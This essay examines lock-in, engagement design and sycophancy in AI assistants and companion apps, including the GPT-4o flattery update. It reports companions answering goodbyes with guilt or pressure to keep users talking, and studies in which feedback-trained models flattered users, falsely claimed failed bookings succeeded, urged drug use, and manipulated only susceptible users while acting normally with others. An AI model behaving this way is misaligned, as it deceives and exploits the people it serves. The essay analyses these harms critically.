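No comparable experiment on chatbots seems to exist, and the best recent evidence on ordinary users is a survey. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, by Jennifer Zou, reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, which helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. The company has a commercial interest in how people use chatbots, but no obvious reason to want lock-in to look strong or weak.

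About four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. The survey asked people to name their main assistant for six kinds of task, including coding, work, personal advice and companionship, and the 43% are those who named at least two different assistants. People who used AI for only one kind of task could not be counted in that group, so the true share who use more than one assistant may be higher.

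| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |

Gemini reaches nearly as many people as ChatGPT, but two-thirds of Gemini's users mainly use another chatbot. Most chatbot users have therefore already tried a rival to the one they mainly use, whereas most Google users had not tried Bing. Unfamiliarity probably explains less of ChatGPT's lead over Gemini than of Google's lead over Bing.

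Experience with the assistants may explain some of ChatGPT's lead over Claude in trust. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That gap was 35 points for Claude and 24 for ChatGPT. This resembles the Bing result, in which people had a higher opinion of the product after trying it. But people who already trusted Claude could equally have been more likely to start using it, and because the survey questioned everyone only once, its data cannot show which came first.

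Coding is the clearest case of people switching to a rival that suits them better. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close behind ChatGPT's 39%, although it was the main assistant for only 7% of users overall. Many of these Claude users presumably had a ChatGPT account and history but still chose Claude for coding, perhaps because answering a coding question usually depends more on the code than on past conversations. Someone could still be locked in to ChatGPT for personal advice while using Claude for work.

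The survey also asked people why they stayed with their main assistant. Gemini's main users rated switching costs lower than any other group, at 2.9 out of 5, yet they were the least likely to split their tasks, at 38%. They seem to stay more because of satisfaction, convenience or inattention than because of anything they would lose. However, self-reports are weak evidence here, because people who have never tried to leave may not know what they would lose by leaving.

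### The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

A wave of ChatGPT users moved to Claude in early 2026, around the time Anthropic launched its tool for importing memories. App-store rankings are a poor guide to how many users switch permanently, because they are based on downloads, which include people who try Claude and soon return to ChatGPT.

Zou's figures from that June give a rough upper limit on the lasting shift. Claude was the main assistant for 7.0% of users and ChatGPT for 58.2%. If everyone who mainly used Claude had switched from ChatGPT in the wave, they would make up 7.0 of 65.2, or about 11%, of the people who would otherwise have had ChatGPT as their main assistant. The real proportion must be lower, since many people had been using Claude since before the wave.

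A small lasting shift would not prove that the remaining ChatGPT users were locked in, because most of them may never have wanted to leave. Those who did leave are better evidence. If many of them returned within a few months and said they missed their old history, that would suggest that losing it made switching hard, whereas if they stayed with the new chatbot, any difficulty was bearable. Testing this would require following the same people for several months, and Zou's survey questioned each person only once.

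On this evidence, lock-in among ordinary chatbot users looks modest. Trying a rival is free, most people have done it, and a large minority use different assistants for different tasks. There is much less evidence about people with years of personal conversations in one account, who have the most to lose by switching and whom the survey does not examine separately. There is also little evidence here about businesses that have built a model into their own software.

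### An experiment that would measure it

The search experiment would need only a few changes to work for chatbots. Researchers could recruit people who mainly use one assistant, record how long each person has used it, and randomly assign them to six groups. A browser extension or phone app could count messages to each assistant without reading them.

| Group | What happens | Compare with | What the difference measures |
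|---|---|---|---|
| Control | They carry on as before | – | – |
| Active choice | They choose an assistant and get help setting it up | Control | Effort of switching, and some inattention |
| Rival, empty memory | They are paid to use a rival for four weeks, then choose | Active choice | Unfamiliarity with the rival |
| Rival, imported memory | The same, but the rival starts with their old record | Rival, empty memory | The part of the record that people can move |
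| Rival, no second choice | As with imported memory, but nobody asks them to choose afterwards | Rival, imported memory | Inattention |
| Same assistant, new account | They are paid to use an empty account with their usual assistant | Control | What the whole record is worth |

Giving users a new account, which the search experiment did not need to do, keeps the product the same and removes only their history. If people then find the assistant less useful, the cause must be the loss of what it had learned. Researchers could also ask each person for the lowest payment they would accept to give up their old account permanently, and carry out the exchange with some of them. For someone moving to the best alternative, that payment would directly measure dependence in dollars.

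Suppose that 20% of people stay with the rival when it starts with an empty memory and 35% when it starts with their old record. The record would then account for the difference of 15 percentage points, and better export and import tools would be the obvious remedy. If both figures were 35% and only 3% of the active-choice group had switched, the main obstacle would be unfamiliarity, and free trials would help more than data rights. If nearly everyone went back to their old assistant even with a full import, they would probably be staying because they like it or are used to it.

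Testing the role of habit would require a longer trial. Some people could use the rival for three months instead of four weeks, to give old habits more time to fade. If many more of them stayed with it than in the four-week group, habit would be a likely reason, although they would also have had longer to learn what the rival does well. Researchers could check for this learning by testing halfway through whether people were still discovering new uses for the rival.

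## Companion apps with levels, streaks and paid intimacy

Some companion apps openly give users points, levels and gifts for coming back, while ChatGPT rewards repeated use indirectly, by remembering more about the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) includes a survey in which a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated companion app. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, combines a general-purpose assistant with a companion app.

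### Ani, Replika and Character.AI

Ani is an animated character in Grok, drawn as a flirtatious, anime-style young woman. xAI launched it in July 2025 for paying subscribers, who could talk to it by voice. Social Media Today reported at the launch that users had to reach a certain relationship level before Ani would move on to sexual content.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how users earned rewards from Grok's companions.

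| What the user does | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Spends time talking, or does things the character "likes" | A higher relationship level |
| Reaches a certain level | Sexual content (as reported at Ani's launch) |
| Keeps up a streak, an unbroken run of use | Clothing for the character |
| Pays for a subscription | Full access to the companions |

xAI does not appear to have published what each level unlocks. The testers also received push notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Some characters acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. Grok offered teenagers only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi, but in long conversations it began to reply in the adult characters' voices and with explicit content. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk "unacceptable".

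These features existed in January 2026, and no one seems to have independently tested them since. Demand for sexual content has not gone away. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual content accounts for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, though that figure covers the whole product, not only its companions.

Replika, which gives each user a single companion, had a similar system years earlier. Users earned experience points by chatting, rose through levels, and collected virtual currency to spend on clothes and personality traits. They could also buy the currency, and a romantic relationship required a subscription.

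Character.AI offers millions of characters, many of them written by other users. Its app has sent notifications in a character's name, making reminders to open the app look like messages from a friend. The company also used affection to discourage people from leaving. In 2025, users who tried to delete their accounts saw a message warning "You'll lose everything", including "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

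### How each reward works

Levels are predictable because the user can see the next reward and knows roughly how to earn it, like a customer with a café loyalty card. The user may try to earn it faster as it gets closer. Levels also help keep users subscribed because progress stays with the app, and someone who has spent weeks raising a relationship level would have to start over on a rival app. Levels motivate users less once there is nothing left to unlock, so the company has a reason to keep adding them.

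Other rewards are unpredictable, like the payouts of a slot machine. A language model can answer the same message in different ways, and perhaps one reply in ten is unusually funny or tender. The user cannot tell which message will bring another reply like that, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Apps that show advertisements or sell extra messages benefit from this more than apps that charge a flat subscription. The variation results from how language models generate text, so it would exist even if no company had planned it as a reward.

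A streak can keep people using an app after they stop enjoying it, because missing a day erases their progress. Suppose an app unlocks an outfit for the character after 30 days in a row, and the outfit is worth $10 to a user. He enjoys the first 15 days and then gets bored, so each further day costs him the equivalent of 50 cents. He carries on because the remaining boredom costs him $7.50, less than the outfit is worth to him. If he had been bored from the first day, the streak would have cost him $15 and he would not have started. If the outfit required 30 days in total rather than in a row, he could take a break and come back when he felt like it.

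The app earns money from those 15 extra days if it shows advertisements. A streak can also help sell a renewal. A subscriber who values the coming month at $15 would normally cancel a $20 plan, but might keep it to avoid losing a nearly finished streak worth $10.

When a companion's warmth depends on payment, the character becomes more distant if the user cancels. Suppose a subscriber gets $12 a month of enjoyment from romantic conversations that free users cannot have. Six months later he enjoys them no more than before, but he would now pay another $15 a month to avoid the sadness of the companion turning distant. The company could then charge him almost $27 a month for $12 of enjoyment. A loyal airline passenger may also pay more to keep a status tier, but losing it would cause little grief.

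### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the company a last chance to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to make the user stay. The replies did so in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five and excludes the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product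 from a public benefit corporation, which gave no such replies.

Advertising does not explain the differences between the five apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but two of them had the highest rates and the third had the lowest. The test also does not show that the companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a clingy reply may come from how somebody wrote the character.

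De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of manipulative replies to goodbyes by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

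| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
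| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed about six times as long after the hint as after a plain farewell, and it did not significantly change their wish to leave the app. The forceful and needy replies held people for less time and made many want to quit. A company that tested all five would probably keep the hint and drop the replies users hate, so customer anger is a poor safeguard against the most effective tactic.

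Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send a few more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had written back at least once. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and 42.8% of people answered politely, as they might with a human. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the effect does not seem to require much attachment.

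The hint added less than 90 seconds to a chat that the researchers had paid people to start and told them to end. The experiments do not show whether such replies bring anyone back the next day. People rated their wish to leave an app they were only imagining, which is weaker evidence than subscribers cancelling. Still, a simple remedy would be for companies to make their companions answer a goodbye with a goodbye, and outsiders could check this with the same automated test.

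### Wanting more while liking less

In a month-long study, Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies attempts to build a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest. They added or subtracted this pattern, called a steering vector, to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

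They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But wanting, which the researchers measured by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, rose in every group, mostly in the final week. It rose faster with the warmer versions and was 6 points higher with them over the whole month. People who had used the warmer versions also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, although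 they felt less understood as the weeks went on.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Wanting rose while liking fell | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose without more wanting | 13.8% |

Random ups and downs alone could put about a quarter of people in each group, so the 23% is less alarming than it may look. Comparing people randomly assigned to warmer or colder versions gives better evidence. With a warmer version, about 4 more people in every 100 (one in 23) came to want the AI more while liking it less. When people also talked about personal matters, the figure was about 9 in 100 (one in 11).

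For those people, dependence grew although the product had not become more enjoyable. This resembles a mild form of harmful addiction in Becker and Murphy's model. A month with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this gap arose because political chats did some good, not because personal ones did harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups in that comparison.

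Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the warmest version. A company that wanted to maximise attachment would therefore avoid the most extreme displays of affection, and its product might look reasonable. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the peak.

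People clearly noticed when the AI had access to earlier chats, but this made little difference to their attachment. Its friendly manner mattered more than its memory, at least over four weeks. If that also holds over longer periods, tools for exporting memory would do little to help someone who is attached to a character.

The trial had no levels, streaks or payments, so its results concern only warmth. But it shows that people can become more attached to a chatbot without getting more from it, and the other rewards could then act on that attachment.

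### What teenagers describe

Trials like this one recruit adults, and much of the evidence about teenagers comes from what they write online. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They narrowed these to 3,930 posts that teenagers had probably written about AI companions, and sorted 17,053 quotations from them into 53 topics.

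In the posts, users described finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing difficult conversations. They also described companions replacing friends and disrupting schoolwork. Many felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion even though they knew it was artificial. Roleplay could turn romantic or sexual against the user's wishes. Outages, model changes and memory limits could disrupt the relationship, so users depended on the company's business decisions as well as on the character.

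These accounts show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users are probably missing. They also used a language model to guess each writer's age from clues such as mentions of exams and teachers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

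Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use by people of any age. They found three patterns, in which people could not stop using chatbots for companionship, acting out stories or asking questions. Rules on simulated affection would therefore miss some heavy users. Finding a substitute activity seemed to help most with acting out stories. Critics dispute the term "addiction" because they see too little evidence that chatbot use seriously impairs people's lives.

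### When a company changes or closes a companion

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Some users had paid for a subscription largely to have a romantic companion, and the chatbot now rejected their advances. De Freitas and colleagues describe the users' reaction as similar to grief. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

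Replika's users lost their characters' familiar behaviour, which depended on software that only the company could run. They kept their accounts and chat histories, so a right to export data would not have helped them much. OpenAI later faced similar distress from users over its model GPT-4o.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Families had sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Meanwhile, it kept billing subscribers as usual and told users how to export their data or delete their accounts.

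Users' conversations also became something to sell. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) describes a $10 million deal that set no privacy limits on the buyer. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data.

On 2 December Character.AI named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which plans to keep the platform running. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but accounts belonging to under-18s do not transfer. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its companions in 2025. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and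 8 December.

The bid for Character.ai's app and business includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.18 in cash per account, and the bid also covers the brand and the AI models. Many accounts are probably inactive, and the investigations and lawsuits may have put buyers off. Even so, the low price suggests that strong attachment among some users does not guarantee a profitable business.

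A user who depends on a companion also depends on the company's survival. Export tools let users save their conversations, which a rival could use to imitate the character, though perhaps not convincingly. Advance notice of a shutdown and refunds would also help. Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend emotional support for people who are leaving, which a bankrupt company may be unable to pay for.

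### Loneliness, games and adult choice

The best argument for companion apps is that they relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticize how the apps reply when users say goodbye, say that earlier research, including their own, supports this. In that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the relief seemed to come from feeling heard.

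Kirk and colleagues' longer trial is less encouraging. Conversations with the warmer versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than conversations with the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month, and people were no less lonely at the end. The two findings are compatible if companions bring short-term relief that does not build up. The trial also recruited from the general population, and very lonely people may gain more. Neither study used levels or streaks, so although the relief of loneliness is a reason to offer companions, it does not justify adding those rewards.

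Defenders can also point out that levels and streaks are ordinary game design. Players enjoy earning things, and many people say a streak helped them keep up a language course. The golf-course study found that a reward card barely changed the behaviour of regular players, and someone who happily talks to Ani every day may be just as unaffected. In the streak example, too, the reward made a difference only once the user had grown bored. But bored users are the ones a streak harms most, because it keeps them using something they no longer enjoy. A language learner usually has a goal outside the app that the streak helps them reach, whereas a streak with Ani mainly leads to more time with Ani.

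Nobody outside the companies seems to have run a randomized test of levels or streaks in a companion app. A company could easily run one by switching them off for some users and comparing how long people stay and how satisfied they are. If people without streaks used the app less but were just as happy with it, the streaks would be benefiting the company and not its users.

The remaining defence is that adults may spend their time and money as they like. Grok's traffic figures suggest that many want sexual content, and a critic's distaste is not evidence of harm. This defence does not cover teenagers, and Common Sense Media found that Grok's website did not check ages, while its app accepted whatever age the user gave. For adults, the defence is strongest when they know what they are agreeing to. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of use changed how much people wanted a companion in future,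 which few new users are likely to expect.

Developers could respect adults' choices by asking users, after a month, whether they want to keep the streaks, levels and notifications, and letting those who decline keep everything they have earned. Developers would have to ask because the search-engine experiment showed that many people never change a default.

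## GPT-4o and training a model on what brings users back

Companies design streaks and relationship levels deliberately, but a chatbot can start flattering people as a side effect of how its developer trains it and chooses between versions. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### How ratings can produce flattery

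OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of that update, explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models. A model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

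Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan. For quality, a candid reply scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. For how well users would rate it, the candid reply scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Before training, the model flatters 20% of the time, so the odds of flattery are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, training pushes the model towards

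odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^((flattery's score − candour's score) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty, here 0.05.

| Invented numbers: weight on user ratings | Candour's score | Flattery's score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Under 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 65% |

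Training amplifies small differences in score, so doubling the weight on ratings from 25% to 50% raises flattery from 3% of replies to 65%, even though nobody in this example wants the model to flatter. Two smaller changes can also add up to a large increase that neither would cause alone. Raising the weight by 12.5 points increases flattery only to 20%, and a second rise of the same size increases it to 65%.

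A company can also end up with a more flattering model when it chooses between finished versions. It usually runs an A/B test, giving each version to a small group of users and comparing the results. Suppose 100,000 people try each of two versions, and 70% of the first group come back the next day, against 71% of the second. That gap is about five times its standard error, so the second version looks clearly better. If the second version also feeds delusions in one user in a thousand, that is 100 people, too few to noticeably change the average. If those people come back more often than other users, they slightly raise the version's return rate and make it look better.

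### Experiments on training for approval

Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, has tested something close to this on real users. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going, and used it to pick the best of several candidates. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The tests did not measure whether users were better off.

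In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. To get good ratings, the models learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through and to encourage a user with a drug problem to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

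These were small models with artificially gullible users, so the simulations showed what could happen rather than what was likely. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found a similar pattern in models trained to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. On the social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience was again simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. The GPT-4o update is better evidence.

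### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version praised people excessively. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

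In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

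OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. They included no test for flattery, and people who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

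In November 2025 the New York Times published a more detailed account of that decision, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that OpenAI had compared several candidate versions, and that users of one, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user, but OpenAI chose it on the basis of the test results.

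OpenAI says that user ratings influenced the training, and the newspaper says that return visits influenced the choice of version. These accounts are compatible. OpenAI doesn't mention daily return visits, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper says that the model was trained directly to bring people back, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the user ratings or from the choice of version.

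OpenAI reversed the update quickly, partly because the flattery was so crude that users noticed it within days. A milder version might have passed the same tests and remained in use, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderate warmth produced the most attachment.

### Replacement, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some found the new model cold, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. Free users who had become attached to GPT-4o therefore had to pay to get it back, whether or not OpenAI had planned it that way.

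OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit flattery. The company also acknowledged that reducing flattery can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. According to the New York Times, this soon became a commercial worry. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Times relied on employees' accounts, and a goal for daily users does not show that anyone made the model more flattering to reach it.

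At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It removed the model on 13 February. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* also dates the withdrawal to February. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if the 0.1% refers to weekly users, it comes to around 800,000 people. The figure is a poor measure of how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because most people on the free plan could no longer choose it, and some who did choose it may have only preferred its writing.

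Users who were attached to GPT-4o had few ways to protect themselves. Like Replika's users, they could keep their chat histories but not the character's manner. More notice would have helped, since they had essentially none in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026.

Retiring GPT-4o is also evidence that OpenAI wasn't interested only in retention, since some users would have paid to keep the model. However, running an old model costs money, and by then GPT-4o had become a legal risk. It was the version involved in many of the incidents in Florida's later lawsuit.

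### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which reports a trial of ChatGPT's effects on its users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

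The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group paired one way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the user liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which resembles an addiction.

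| Comparison | What the researchers found | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users | The mode was, but the amount of use was not |
| Personal or open-ended conversations | Personal ones led to slightly more loneliness but tended to lower dependence | Yes |
| More or less daily use | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and socialised less | No |

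The finding in the last row bears most directly on a company's incentive to increase use, but it is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use ChatGPT more. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. It also had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT.

The questionnaire on emotional dependence measured feelings such as craving, but not dependence in the economic sense, which is how much worse off people would be if they stopped using ChatGPT. To measure that, the researchers would have had to take ChatGPT away from some participants and track the effects. An expressive voice also differs from flattery, so the results cannot show how the April update affected people.

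Later trials came closer to doing that. Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm a model was, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomised whether a chatbot flattered people. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

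This is good evidence for the mechanism behind the April update. If people prefer flattering answers that leave them less able to resolve a quarrel, a company that trains on ratings or selects for return visits will tend to get more of those answers. But the experiments measured willingness to return, not actual visits, and someone who later regretted taking the chatbot's advice might not come back.

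### Advertising and time spent

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and it began testing them in the United States on 9 February. The labelled advertisements appeared below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as mental health. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

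The promise matters because advertising lets an extra answer on the free plan pay for itself, and makes a user who will never subscribe worth keeping. But the promise leaves out return visits. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. It treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, which is often true. Someone who gets a good answer about a tax form in two minutes will probably come back with the next form. But people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them, and the version the New York Times report focused on had done well on return visits. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still choose a model that makes people dependent.

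In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. Both figures come from OpenAI's own classification of conversations. If OpenAI regularly published the share of users showing attachment and let outsiders check the method, a rise after advertising began would be a warning sign, but a steady share would not prove that the company had ignored return visits.

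A better test would use the A/B tests that OpenAI already runs. For each pair of versions, OpenAI could publish how many people came back, how many got what they came for, and how satisfied they were when asked again a month later. If it repeatedly chose versions that brought more people back without making them more satisfied a month later, it would be selecting for something other than usefulness. OpenAI does not appear to have published such results. Outsiders can test whether a model flatters people or tries to prolong a goodbye, but they can't tell from this why the company chose that model.

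### What the states allege

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, made Florida the first state to sue OpenAI and gives the most explicit account of a commercial motive. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to prolong conversations by agreeing with users, because longer conversations generate more data and make purchases more likely. Quartz reports a related claim that constant affirmation fosters an unhealthy emotional dependence and pressures people into paying for premium plans.

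The claim about purchases is plausible for people on the free plan, who may subscribe when they reach its usage limits. It is weaker for people who already pay a flat fee, because giving them more answers only adds to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI admits that the April update flattered people, but it attributes this to a mistake in combining reward signals, which is different from engineering a model to keep people talking.

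On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common, so they are closer to one argument than to eight. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They support this charge by alleging that OpenAI manipulated people to increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as signs of this.

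Texas followed on 23 October, suing both OpenAI and Altman personally. The state alleges that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the petition's further claim that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users".

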